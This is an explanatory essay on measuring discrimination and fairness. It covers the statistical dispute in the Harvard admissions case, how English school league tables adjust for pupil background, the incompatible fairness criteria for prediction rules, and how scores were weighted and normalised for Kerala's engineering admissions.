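Five economists supported this in a brief to the court, *Brief of Economists Michael P. Keane, Hanming Fang, Yingyao Hu* (Keane, Fang and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that Card accepted the general principle of leaving out variables that race directly influences. They thought it implausible that essays or references could explain the gap, because that would mean assuming without evidence that Asian Americans wrote weaker essays, although they scored about the same as white applicants on the verbal test.

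Card controlled for the personal rating. When the case went to appeal, eighteen economists, including George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, supported him in *Brief of Professors of Economics as Amici Curiae in Support of Defendant-Appellee* (Akerlof, Baum, Dynarski and colleagues, 2020). They argued that an analyst should include whatever the decision-makers actually used, unless there is a compelling reason, independent of the results, to leave it out. The personal rating drew on essays and references whose content the database did not otherwise record. Admissions officers had testified that they did not consider race when giving it, and the judge believed them. There was also some evidence that the references differed by race. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants and 37% of Asian Americans had very strong references.

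Akerlof and colleagues also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency. His method, applied to the academic and extracurricular ratings, suggested that officers favoured Asian Americans. He attributed that result to information missing from the data, but the gap in the personal rating to bias.

Arcidiacono and colleagues have an answer to this. They argue that Asian Americans were ahead on the recorded characteristics that predict good academic and extracurricular ratings, so it was reasonable to suppose they were ahead on unrecorded ones too. Asian Americans were also ahead on the recorded characteristics that predict a good personal rating, but their personal ratings were lower. The argument is sound in form, but the evidence for it is thin. Asian Americans' lead on the characteristics that predict the personal rating was 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for the academic rating and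 0.11 for the extracurricular one. A lead that small is almost no evidence of what their essays were like.

The comparison with alumni is also weaker than it first appears. With the other recorded characteristics held constant, alumni also rated Asian Americans below white applicants, though by less than half as much as officers did. Akerlof and colleagues add that alumni relied on a short meeting, whereas officers read the whole file. Still, nobody at the trial identified what in the files would account for the rest of the gap. The judge wrote that it had not been "fully and satisfactorily explained", and Harvard did not offer a rival model that eliminated it.

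In another calculation, Card adjusted the academic, extracurricular and personal ratings to remove the racial effects that Arcidiacono had estimated, and again found no significant penalty in admissions. The adjustment raised Asian Americans' personal ratings, which helped their case, but lowered their academic and extracurricular ratings, which hurt it. Anyone who thinks the academic and extracurricular advantages were genuine would object to lowering those two ratings.

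### Athletes, legacies and the other choices

The experts also disagreed about which applicants to study. Harvard admitted 43.6% of recruited athletes, children of alumni and other specially favoured applicants, compared with 5.5% of everyone else. These favoured groups made up roughly 30% of the admitted class. They included over 9% of white applicants but under 2.5% of Asian American applicants. Arcidiacono accepted that Harvard probably did not discriminate within these groups.

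Arcidiacono left out the favoured applicants because the accusation concerned everyone else. He and his colleagues compare the case to a football team accused of discriminating against Black quarterbacks, which could not clear itself by showing that it treated players in other positions fairly. They also left these applicants out because weak academic ratings hurt their chances far less, so analysing the two groups together made academic strength look less important than it was for typical applicants. Keane and colleagues agreed, noting that favoured applicants received personal attention that others did not.

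Card's side replied that all applicants went through the same basic process and competed for the same places, and that a model could include a separate allowance for each kind of special status. Akerlof and colleagues compared leaving out applicants with special status to excluding professional athletes from a study of how exercise affects adults' hearts. Adding these applicants to Arcidiacono's model reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. The football analogy fits the question of whether Harvard penalised typical Asian American applicants, which was the plaintiffs' complaint, while the exercise analogy fits questions about Harvard's admissions as a whole.

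The dispute over parental occupation was about data quality. Card controlled for it because Harvard had the information and it differed by race. Arcidiacono objected that the categories changed from year to year in ways that could not reflect real changes in employment. For instance, the number of applicants' mothers listed as unemployed fell from 2,360 in one year to 10 in the next. Card answered that his models treated each year separately, so the categories only had to be consistent within a year.

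That was one of his reasons for analysing the years separately. The other was that applicants compete only with people applying in the same year, and Harvard's priorities change over time. Arcidiacono pooled the six years to get more statistical power, while allowing for some changes over time. Their last disagreement was over poverty. Harvard favoured applicants its officers marked as disadvantaged, but Arcidiacono found that the label gave African American applicants no extra benefit, so he let its effect differ by race. A model that assumes the same effect for everybody will understate how much the label should have helped Asian Americans, who were more likely than white applicants to have it.

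*How to Detect Discrimination*, in City Journal, compares a table of such choices to a magic trick that makes a finding of bias disappear. The next table works in the opposite direction, starting with Card's model, applied only to typical applicants, and changing one choice at a time. The figures come from Arcidiacono and colleagues, as Card never estimated the model without the favoured applicants. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

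| Version of Card's model | Six years pooled | Years analysed separately, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| As Card specified it | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Effect of disadvantage can differ by race | −0.32* | −0.29 |
| Parental occupation left out | −0.37* | −0.39* |
| Personal rating left out | −0.65* | −0.56* |
| All three changes | −0.95* | −0.90* |

Pooling the years makes little difference, as Keane and colleagues also observed. Whether to control for the personal rating matters most, changing the estimate by about 0.4 points. The asterisks exaggerate the importance of some of the other choices, because an estimate of −0.32 is marked as significant and one of −0.29 is not, though the two are nearly equal.

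The choice of controls also matters in Arcidiacono's preferred model. Adding the personal rating cut the estimated penalty from 1.02 points to 0.54. Adding parental occupation and intended career instead cut it to 0.75, and adding all three cut it to 0.34. All of these estimates remained statistically significant.

Without the personal rating, Card's model gave a negative effect for typical applicants in the first five of the six years, ranging from −0.34 to −0.97. These estimates don't support the argument by Akerlof and colleagues that Arcidiacono's findings depended on an unusually strong result in a single year. The last year was the only one in which Harvard chose its students after the lawsuit began. The timing suggests that Harvard may have changed its behaviour, but one year's result is too imprecise to show that it did.

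Burroughs called both approaches "econometrically defensible". She preferred Card's treatment of favoured applicants, separate years and parental occupation, and Arcidiacono's treatment of disadvantage. She considered results with and without the personal rating. The effect was statistically significant only without it, and was well under one percentage point in both cases. She accepted that unconscious bias might have lowered Asian Americans' personal ratings slightly, but thought most of the gap more likely came from references, other influences outside Harvard, or real differences between applicants. She concluded that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated.

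"Under one percentage point" is accurate but can mislead, because Harvard admits only about 5% of typical applicants. A penalty of half a percentage point would take away about a tenth of the places that a group with that admission rate might otherwise have won.

### What the experts were disagreeing about

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticises the usual test for discrimination, which asks whether the same person would have had a different result if only their race had been different. This test treats race as a trait that can be changed on its own. If race is instead a position in society, bound up with where people live and how others see them, nobody can change it and keep everything else the same. An analyst who describes two applicants as alike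 except for race has already decided which consequences of race to disregard.

Hu develops the point in *Direct Effects* (2020), also for Phenomenal World. Suppose race affects wages partly because employers steer people of different races into different kinds of work. One analyst controls for the kind of work and reports a small "direct effect" of race. Another regards the steering as part of how race operates, so does not control for the kind of work, and reports a large one. Even if they agree about every fact and causal link, they will report different amounts of discrimination. Hu says opposing experts in discrimination cases mostly agree on how to do the calculations but disagree about what to include. She thinks their language hides the real disagreement, which is about what discrimination is.

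This explains the dispute over references at Harvard. Suppose teachers tend to call Asian American pupils hard-working but call white pupils leaders for the same behaviour. Controlling for a personal rating based on those references treats the resulting gap as not Harvard's responsibility. Burroughs took that view, writing that admissions officers were not responsible for any effect of race on the letters they received. Someone who thinks a university discriminates when it knowingly acts on biased letters could still disagree with her after they had both read every letter.

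It explains other parts of the dispute less well. Whether Harvard's officers gave Asian Americans lower personal ratings than they would have given white applicants with the same files is a factual question. Harvard could investigate it by having officers rate copies of the same files with signs of race removed or altered. Better data would narrow that disagreement and settle whether the occupation records were reliable. The experts disagreed about both the facts and what discrimination is, and they could not separate the two disagreements using a single coefficient.

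For this narrower kind of question, defenders of causal models reply that researchers can study the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. The analyst picks a moment, such as when an officer opens a file, and treats everything earlier as fixed. Researchers can change perceptions experimentally, for example by sending employers identical CVs under different names. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, suggest dividing race into components, some of which researchers can vary. Neither approach requires anyone to imagine a person's whole life with a different race.

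Hu accepts that the CV experiments reveal real discrimination, but she objects to treating them as a definition of it. Researchers match the CVs on qualifications but not on favourite colour because they already believe that employers are entitled to consider qualifications and not favourite colour. Greiner and Rubin's choice of moment involves a similar judgement, since measuring from when the officer opens the file excludes whatever the teacher did. A defender can concede this and still say that the method gives a clear answer once someone has stated the question. That seems right, provided that whoever reports the answer also reports the question. An estimate of zero discrimination from the moment the officer opened the file doesn't show that the admissions system as a whole treated people fairly.

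### School league tables in England

Governments face the same choice when they rank schools. A school that takes in eleven-year-olds who already do well will usually have good exam results at sixteen, so raw results reflect the intake more than the teaching.

From 2006, England's school league tables included a measure called contextual value added. It compared each pupil's exam results with those of pupils who had similar earlier results and shared characteristics such as poverty, ethnicity, sex, special educational needs and first language. The government abolished it in a 2010 white paper. Ministers said the public found it hard to understand and that it predicted pupils' success less well than raw results did. They also objected on principle to expecting different progress from children because of their ethnicity or family circumstances.

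The objection on principle is serious. If poor children make less progress nationally, a measure that controls for poverty will rate a school as average when its poor pupils fall behind at the usual rate. Ministers thought this excused low expectations. But if the measure leaves poverty out, everything poverty does to a child between eleven and sixteen counts against the school, including its effects at home.

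If poor children tend to go to worse schools, controlling for poverty also removes some of the real difference in school quality, which is called included-variable bias. Leaving poverty out produces omitted-variable bias. The ministers' complaint that the measure predicted success poorly is less persuasive, because the measure was meant to isolate the school's contribution. A parent who wants to know how well a child will do needs a different measure from an inspector who wants to know how well a school teaches.

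Tes, an education magazine, dates the introduction of a new measure, Progress 8, to 2016. It controls only for earlier attainment. For each pupil:

Progress 8 score = (pupil's points across eight subject slots − average points of pupils nationally with the same primary-school results) ÷ 10

English and maths count double, which is why the formula divides by ten. If a pupil earns 52 points and similar pupils average 47, the score is +0.5, or half a grade better per slot. A school's score is the average across its pupils, and the government sorts schools into five bands from "well below average" to "well above average". Progress 8 still adjusts for some effects of poverty, because it compares a poor child who was already behind at eleven with others who were also behind, but it does not adjust for the effects of poverty after that age.

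Leckie and Goldstein (2019), in *The Importance of Adjusting for Pupil Background in School Value-Added Models*, recalculated schools' scores to account for pupils' backgrounds. About a fifth of schools moved by more than 500 places in the national ranking, and around 40% of those the government classed as underperforming would no longer have been classed that way. The apparent differences between regions and between types of school also changed. Leckie and Goldstein concluded that the official measure was likely to reward and punish the wrong schools. Their results show that adjusting for background greatly affects the rankings, but not that every school that moved up had been misjudged, because the adjustment may attribute to pupils' backgrounds some poor progress that the school caused.

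Controlling for a variable also requires a record of it. The government cancelled primary-school tests in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and the pupils who missed them reached their final school exams in 2025 and 2026. The Department for Education therefore could not calculate Progress 8 for those two exam years, as its *Secondary accountability measures* (2025) explains. The department decided not to replace the measure and continued to publish the others, including raw attainment.

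The government consulted on a revised version of Progress 8 until 4 May 2026. According to Schools Week's *DfE ignores Francis review and proposes sweeping Progress 8 reform*, the proposal keeps places for English and maths, reserves two for science, and gives the remaining four to a mixture of humanities, creative subjects and languages. It would first apply to exams taken in 2029. Whole School SEND's *DfE launches KS4 consultation on progress measures* describes another proposed measure that would appear alongside Progress 8, for pupils who start secondary school far behind, including some from disadvantaged backgrounds.

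According to Schools Week, the department also plans to publish three years of each school's progress scores, along with the number and characteristics of its pupils and a note on uncertainty. Parents could then see whether a school with a low score has many poor pupils, but they would have to decide for themselves how much allowance to make for that.

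## Choosing among fairness criteria that cannot all be met

Once the college has decided which groups of applicants to compare, it still has to decide what should be equal between them. It could admit the same share of each group, for instance, or reject good applicants at the same rate in each. Both sound fair, but a rule that does one usually won't do the other.

Suppose the governors have agreed to trust one outcome, passing the first year. Let Y = 1 for an applicant who would pass and Y = 0 for one who would fail. D = 1 means that the college admits the applicant, D = 0 that it doesn't, S is the applicant's score, and G is the group, A or B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines four criteria that researchers often propose for rules of this kind. In terms of admissions, they are:

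- Equal selection rates: the college admits the same share of each group. P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equal error rates: among applicants who would fail, the college admits the same share of each group (the false positive rate, FPR), and among those who would pass, it rejects the same share of each (the false negative rate, FNR). P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B), and P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B).
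- Equal success rates among those selected: the same share of each group's admitted students pass (the positive predictive value, PPV). P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).
- Calibration: applicants with the same score are equally likely to pass, whichever group they belong to. For every score s, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

A calibrated score does not guarantee equal success rates among the students admitted. Suppose a college admits everyone with at least a 60% chance of passing. If most students admitted from group A have a 90% chance and most from group B have a 65% chance, group A's students will pass more often, even though every score is accurate.

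### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict comes from base rates, the share of each group that would pass. In the next table, half of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's would pass. The college has equalised the success rate and the false negative rate across the two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pass | 50 | 30 |
| Admitted, and pass | 40 | 24 |
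| Admitted, but fail | 10 | 6 |
| Success rate among those admitted | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 6 of 30 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 6 of 70 = 8.6% |

The false positive rates differ, and nothing could have made them equal without changing the other two measures. Chouldechova's identity shows why. Let p be a group's base rate and N its number of applicants.

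1. The college admits p × N × (1 − FNR) applicants who pass.
2. For every admitted student who passes, (1 − PPV)/PPV fail. With a success rate of 80%, that is one failure for every four passes.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of admitted students who fail. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N applicants who would fail gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086 for group B. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the rule produces no false positives.

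The governors could give up something else. To make both error rates 20% in group B, the college would have to admit 24 applicants who would pass and 14 who would fail, and its success rate in that group would drop to 63%. To match group A's selection rate, it would have to admit 50 people from group B, where only 30 would pass, so at least 20 of those admitted would fail.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their first condition is a slightly stricter form of calibration, under which 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, must pass. The second is that applicants who would pass have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that applicants who would fail have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only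 if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of those who would pass and x the average score of those who would fail. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. Perfect prediction is an exception because x is then 0 and y is 1, which leaves the fraction on the right undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to admissions tutors who put a percentage on each file.

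Both results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's chance of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Both claims were correct. The rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score that was equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

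Experts on educational and employment tests had known about the conflict for decades. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) quotes Hunter and Schmidt, who wrote in 1976 that definitions of fairness close to these two "almost invariably conflict".

### Belief, action and the cost of mistakes

If the criteria can't all be met, it matters which of them are relevant to fairness. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that they correspond to different questions. She imagines a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues. About three quarters of the positive results are correct in each group (60 of 80 for Greens and 16 of 21 for Blues). But the test gives false positives to 20 of the 34 healthy Greens and only 5 of the 62 healthy Blues, and it misses only 6 of the 66 sick Greens but 22 of the 38 sick Blues.

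A doctor deciding what to believe about a patient with a positive result can ignore which group the patient belongs to. Deciding what to do also requires a view about how bad each kind of mistake is, and Hellman holds that fairness usually concerns what people do. She therefore looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives. If a test errs towards false alarms for one group and missed cases for the other, mistakes affecting one group may be being treated as less serious. But the imbalance may also arise only because the disease is more common in one group, so Hellman treats it as a reason to suspect unfairness, such as biased data, without claiming that it is unfair in itself.

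Long also starts from the seriousness of mistakes but defends calibration. On this view, a fair procedure weighs the two kinds of mistake and sets its threshold accordingly. If the governors think that admitting someone who fails is four times as bad as rejecting someone who would pass, they should admit applicants with at least a 4/(4 + 1) = 80% chance of passing. If the scores understate group B's chances, so that a score of 80% means a real chance of 90%, the college is holding group B to a stricter standard without knowing it. This is a good answer to Hellman because it shows that what a score means affects how the college treats people as well as what it believes about them.

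Requiring equal false positive rates has the opposite effect. When base rates differ, a college with calibrated scores can usually equalize false positive rates only by setting different thresholds for the two groups, even if mistakes harm both groups equally. Long does not object to different thresholds when the harms differ. For example, a rejection might do more damage to applicants who have no other offers, which would be a reason to be more lenient with them whatever the base rates were.

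Long gives the example of a teacher marking essays from two classes of 30. In the first class, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the second class the numbers are reversed. In both classes, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in the first class get a B instead, compared with 40% in the second. Long argues that a student in the second class who complains about this has misunderstood the figures, since a B is no more likely to be wrong in one class than in the other.

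The example is slightly flawed, because the marker's As are correct 18 times out of 20 in the first class and only 6 times out of 10 in the second. A college relying on those As would be misled about the second class. Making every grade 80% reliable in both classes removes the flaw and widens the gap, to about 7% and 47%, so the statistical point holds. The remaining disagreement is about whose knowledge counts. The marker doesn't know which essays deserve an A and can truthfully tell any student that a B has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. A student who did write an A essay will want to know how the marker treated other people who wrote A essays, and those in the other class did much better.

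### Coins and people

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to settle the matter with a case in which nobody could suspect unfairness. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The predictor uses the labelled chance as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as the labelled chances imply.

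| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 with 75%, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with 60%, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Success rate among those selected | 75% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven fairness criteria from the literature, and this predictor satisfies only calibration and violates the other ten. It does worse in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50 and therefore harder to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain the violations, since the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, though he allows that violating one may be evidence that something is wrong. He also doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness.

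One reply is that the coin case is too far from any real use of prediction. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, but a college has to estimate an applicant's chances from other people's records and decide which people are similar enough to count.

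The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes further replies based on the history of real groups. David Gray Grant notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success. A capable applicant whose school taught no advanced maths may have no way to show that they would pass, whereas everyone in Hedden's rooms has a label containing all the relevant information. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owners could improve it at a reasonable cost. They accept that this depends on the group's situation and would not hold in every imaginable world, so an example with no background injustice can't refute their argument.

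According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes matching people from the two groups who are alike in everything except group membership, then applying the criteria for error rates and success rates to the matched pairs. This removes much of the conflict between the criteria, but deciding what counts as alike brings back the dispute over which differences to control for.

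In a 2025 reply to Hedden, Lily Hu challenged calibration, the one criterion Hedden had not rejected. She argued that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups and not for others. Among applicants with a score of 70%, men and women might both pass 70% of the time, while rural applicants pass 80% of the time and urban applicants 60%. Unless prediction is perfect, calibration will fail for some division of the applicants, so Hu denies that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. A defender of calibration can answer that only socially important groups matter. That seems reasonable, but it makes the coin example somewhat less appealing, because the example was supposed to show what fairness requires without any facts about society.

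Hedden's argument establishes that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but it has less force against people who, like Hellman, treat them as a sign of possible unfairness. In 2025, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King likewise treated an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that the person using the algorithm does not care equally about both groups.

### When equal rates do harm

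In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the more practical objection that imposing equal error rates can hurt the people it was meant to protect. They generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. This will usually produce different error rates across groups, because error rates depend on how many people in each group are far from the threshold as well as on how the rule treats those close to it.

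They tested the idea on the Broward County data by estimating each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and supposing that courts should detain anyone above 25%. Equalising false positive rates with the least overall loss would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument only works in this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. Since victims of violence mostly know their attackers, Black communities would bear most of the harm from these releases.

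Making predictions less accurate for one group can also equalize false positive rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately did this to the predictions for Black defendants, the rates matched once those predictions were barely better than chance. Courts relying on such predictions would detain defendants largely by chance rather than by risk.

In the college example, the comparable harm would fall on group B students who get in under a lower threshold, fail, and leave with debts. How serious the harm is depends on how they would have fared without a place, and some might prefer to take the risk.

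Corbett-Davies and Goel criticize calibration almost as strongly. A bank that scores people only by their neighbourhood can have perfectly calibrated scores if Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often. If most Black applicants live in areas with high default rates, the bank can still reject nearly all of them, including those with excellent finances. A college could do the same by scoring applicants on their school's past results and ignoring their own. A calibration requirement therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the institution use the relevant information it has.

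Their own approach depends on a trustworthy target variable. Suppose biased marking makes every group B applicant's recorded chance of passing ten points lower than it should be. A single threshold of 60% on the recorded outcome then requires group A applicants to have a real chance of 60% and group B applicants a real chance of 70%. Weerts and colleagues point out that a lower threshold for group B would restore equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias and acknowledge that it has no easy solution. They suggest choosing outcomes that are less prone to it, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor drug offences. Failing to do so can cause serious harm, as it did at the hospital that used cost to stand in for need.

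Most of the rival criteria share a weakness, because error rates, success rates and calibration are all calculated as if the recorded outcome were true. Equal selection rates don't depend on the recorded outcome, which makes them attractive when nobody trusts the records, but the governors must then assume that unbiased records would support equal rates.

Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness build in the decision-maker's interests and count as bias only what departs from them, such as a lender turning away profitable customers. Better records would not remove this problem. A college that set its threshold to protect its pass rate could be open to the same criticism even if it applied the threshold with perfect consistency. Kasy proposes that researchers study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and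 within them.

### A fairness criterion as a proxy

A fairness criterion is a proxy for a moral claim, and Weerts and colleagues try to identify when the proxy works. Equal selection rates make sense if the groups have the same potential, unjust circumstances explain why they now differ, and everyone benefits from being chosen. A shortlist for job interviews might meet those conditions. A treatment with severe side effects would not, because it benefits only people who need it. If poor nutrition has made a disease more common in one group, treating both groups at the same rate would leave some of that group's patients untreated, adding to the injustice. Equal error rates are easier to defend when the records are sound but the model predicts less well for one group.

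Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race. This principle helps to connect a fairness criterion with its justification. If the governors think that only the ability to pass justifies a place, the principle points towards equal error rates, since everyone who would pass should have the same chance of getting in. If they think that the present gap between the groups comes entirely from bad schooling and justifies no difference in outcomes, it points towards equal selection rates. Governors who could not agree on the meaning of "deserving" may well disagree here too. Official guidance is unlikely to help them, because policy documents on AI contain little about how to choose between competing versions of fairness, as Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough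 AI*.

Weerts and colleagues support their warning about turning a fairness criterion into a target by examining a well-known technique that equalises error rates. It gives each group its own threshold and, where that isn't enough, decides some cases at random. If a diagnostic model works better for one group than the other, the technique can make the rates equal only by making the better predictions worse, which improves no one's diagnosis in the other group. Philosophers call this levelling down. Making one group's predictions worse is easier to defend in admissions, where places are limited and a mistaken rejection in one group opens a place for someone in the other.

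Equal selection rates are especially easy to achieve without treating people well. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 40 of whom would pass if admitted, and a college reserves 20 places for each group. Its staff read group A's files carefully but then run short of time and choose group B's students by lot.

| | Group A (careful reading) | Group B (lottery, on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
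| Admitted students who pass | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Would pass, but rejected | 22 of 40 (55%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Would fail, but admitted | 2 of 60 (3%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

An auditor who looked only at selection rates would find nothing wrong. American employers often check hiring tools with such a test, the "four-fifths rule", which flags a tool if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it both misses practices that deserve scrutiny and flags some that don't. Here the college would easily satisfy the rule while rejecting four in five of group B's able applicants. The following year, someone might cite group B's 40% pass rate as evidence that its applicants are weaker.

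This college would fail the other criteria, but it could satisfy them by choosing group A's students by lot as well. The two groups would then have the same expected selection rate, error rates and success rate, and a score of 40% for every applicant would be perfectly calibrated. However, about ten fewer of the college's students would pass.

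## Setting the weights and scales

A fairness criterion leaves much of a scoring rule open. Even if the college's governors agree that both groups of applicants should have equal success rates, several mixtures of exam marks, essays and school grades might achieve this, and each would admit different people. The governors still have to decide how much each component counts, and the percentage they set for a component can differ greatly from its actual influence on the result.

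### Nominal and effective weight

Suppose an exam and an essay each have a nominal weight of 50%. Exam marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of applicants score between 45 and 75. Essay marks average 65, and their standard deviation is only 3 because the markers avoid very high and very low marks.

| | Exam | Essay | Total at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 60 | 71 | 65.5 |
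| Owen | 75 | 62 | 68.5 |

Nadia has an average exam mark and an essay in the top 2% or 3%. Owen has a good exam mark and a poor essay. Owen finishes ahead because exam marks have five times the spread of essay marks, so a good exam mark counts for far more than an excellent essay. If the two sets of marks are unrelated and follow bell curves, half of all pairs of applicants will rank in opposite orders on the exam and the essay, and the applicant with the better exam mark will finish ahead in 87% of those pairs.

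A component's effective weight is the influence it actually has on the ranking. One common way to measure it is as a share of the variation in the total:

effective weight = nominal weight × covariance of the component with the total ÷ variance of the total

Covariance measures how much two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Here the exam has an effective weight of 96% and the essay 4%. To give them equal influence, the governors could convert each mark into standard deviations above or below average. Nadia would then score 0 + 2 = 2 and Owen 1 − 1 = 0. Alternatively, they could keep the original marks and give the essay five times the exam's nominal weight, which would also put Nadia ahead.

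Effective weights also depend on how the components correlate. Suppose maths, physics and an essay have the same spread and count for a third each. If maths and physics marks have a correlation of 0.8 and neither correlates with the essay mark, the effective weights are 39%, 39% and 22%. Maths and physics gain weight because the same people tend to do well in both.

Stretching the essay marks helps if the markers saw real differences between applicants but were too timid to spread their marks. If the applicants write about equally well, though, stretching makes trivial differences decisive. The college could check by having a second person mark a sample of the essays. If the two markers rank them very differently, the small gaps are mostly noise.

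### Engineering admissions in Kerala

Scaling becomes harder when marks come from different exam boards. In the Indian state of Kerala, half of an engineering applicant's score comes from the KEAM entrance exam and half from final-year school marks in maths, physics and chemistry. Some applicants take the state board's exams, and others take those of national boards such as CBSE. Because the boards marked so differently, the state began adjusting their marks in 2012.

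The CEE's *Prospectus 2025* (2025), issued by Kerala's Commissioner for Entrance Examinations, gives the formula, which an expert committee had approved in 2011. For each subject:

adjusted mark = common mean + common spread × (mark − board mean) ÷ board spread

"Spread" is the standard deviation. The board's figures cover everyone who passed the subject with that board in that year, and the common figures pool the results of four boards since 2009.

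Onmanorama (2021), a Kerala news site, published one year's figures for physics. The state board's marks had a mean of 78.94 and a spread of 17.13, while the common mean and spread were 69.22 and 15.31. For a state-board student with 91.66%, the formula gives 69.22 + 15.31 × (91.66 − 78.94) ÷ 17.13, or about 80.6. State-board students complained of such losses, and the highest-ranked state-board student came 68th that year.

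A loss of 11 marks may be fair. The formula gives an average student from any board the same adjusted mark, which is right if the boards' average students are equally good. If the state board marks generously, as Kerala Kaumudi reported, the deduction corrects for that, but if its students have learned more, it takes away marks they earned. Either explanation could produce the same mean and spread.

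In 2025 the government switched to a simpler formula:

adjusted mark = mark ÷ highest mark on that board × 100

It also changed the weights of maths, physics and chemistry within the school half from 1:1:1 to 5:3:2, which is the ratio of questions in the entrance exam. In the total score, this raised the nominal weight of maths from 42% to 50% and cut that of chemistry from 27% to 20%.

Changing only the formula can reverse the order of two students. In this invented example, the common mean is 70 and the common spread is 12.

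| | Student on board A | Student on board B |
|---|---|---|
| Board's mean, spread and top mark | 60, 15, 100 | 75, 10, 98 |
| Student's mark | 84 | 90 |
| Old formula | 70 + 12 × 24/15 = 89.2 | 70 + 12 × 15/10 = 88.0 |
| New formula | 84/100 × 100 = 84.0 | 90/98 × 100 = 91.8 |

The old formula rewards the student on board A for being further above the board's average, relative to its spread. Under the new formula, a student's adjusted mark depends only on their own mark and the board's top mark, so a single brilliant student can lower the adjusted marks of everyone else on the board. When two boards both have a top mark of 100, students compete on their original marks.

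The government changed the formula very late. It had published the rules in February 2025 and held the exam in April. On 2 June a review committee advised that a new formula needed detailed study and was not feasible that year. The government changed the rules anyway at 16:48 on 1 July, and the rank list came out exactly an hour later. Onmanorama's *KEAM 2025 results out; check out new normalisation formula here* (2025) linked the formula to the report of an expert panel of statisticians and engineering professors.

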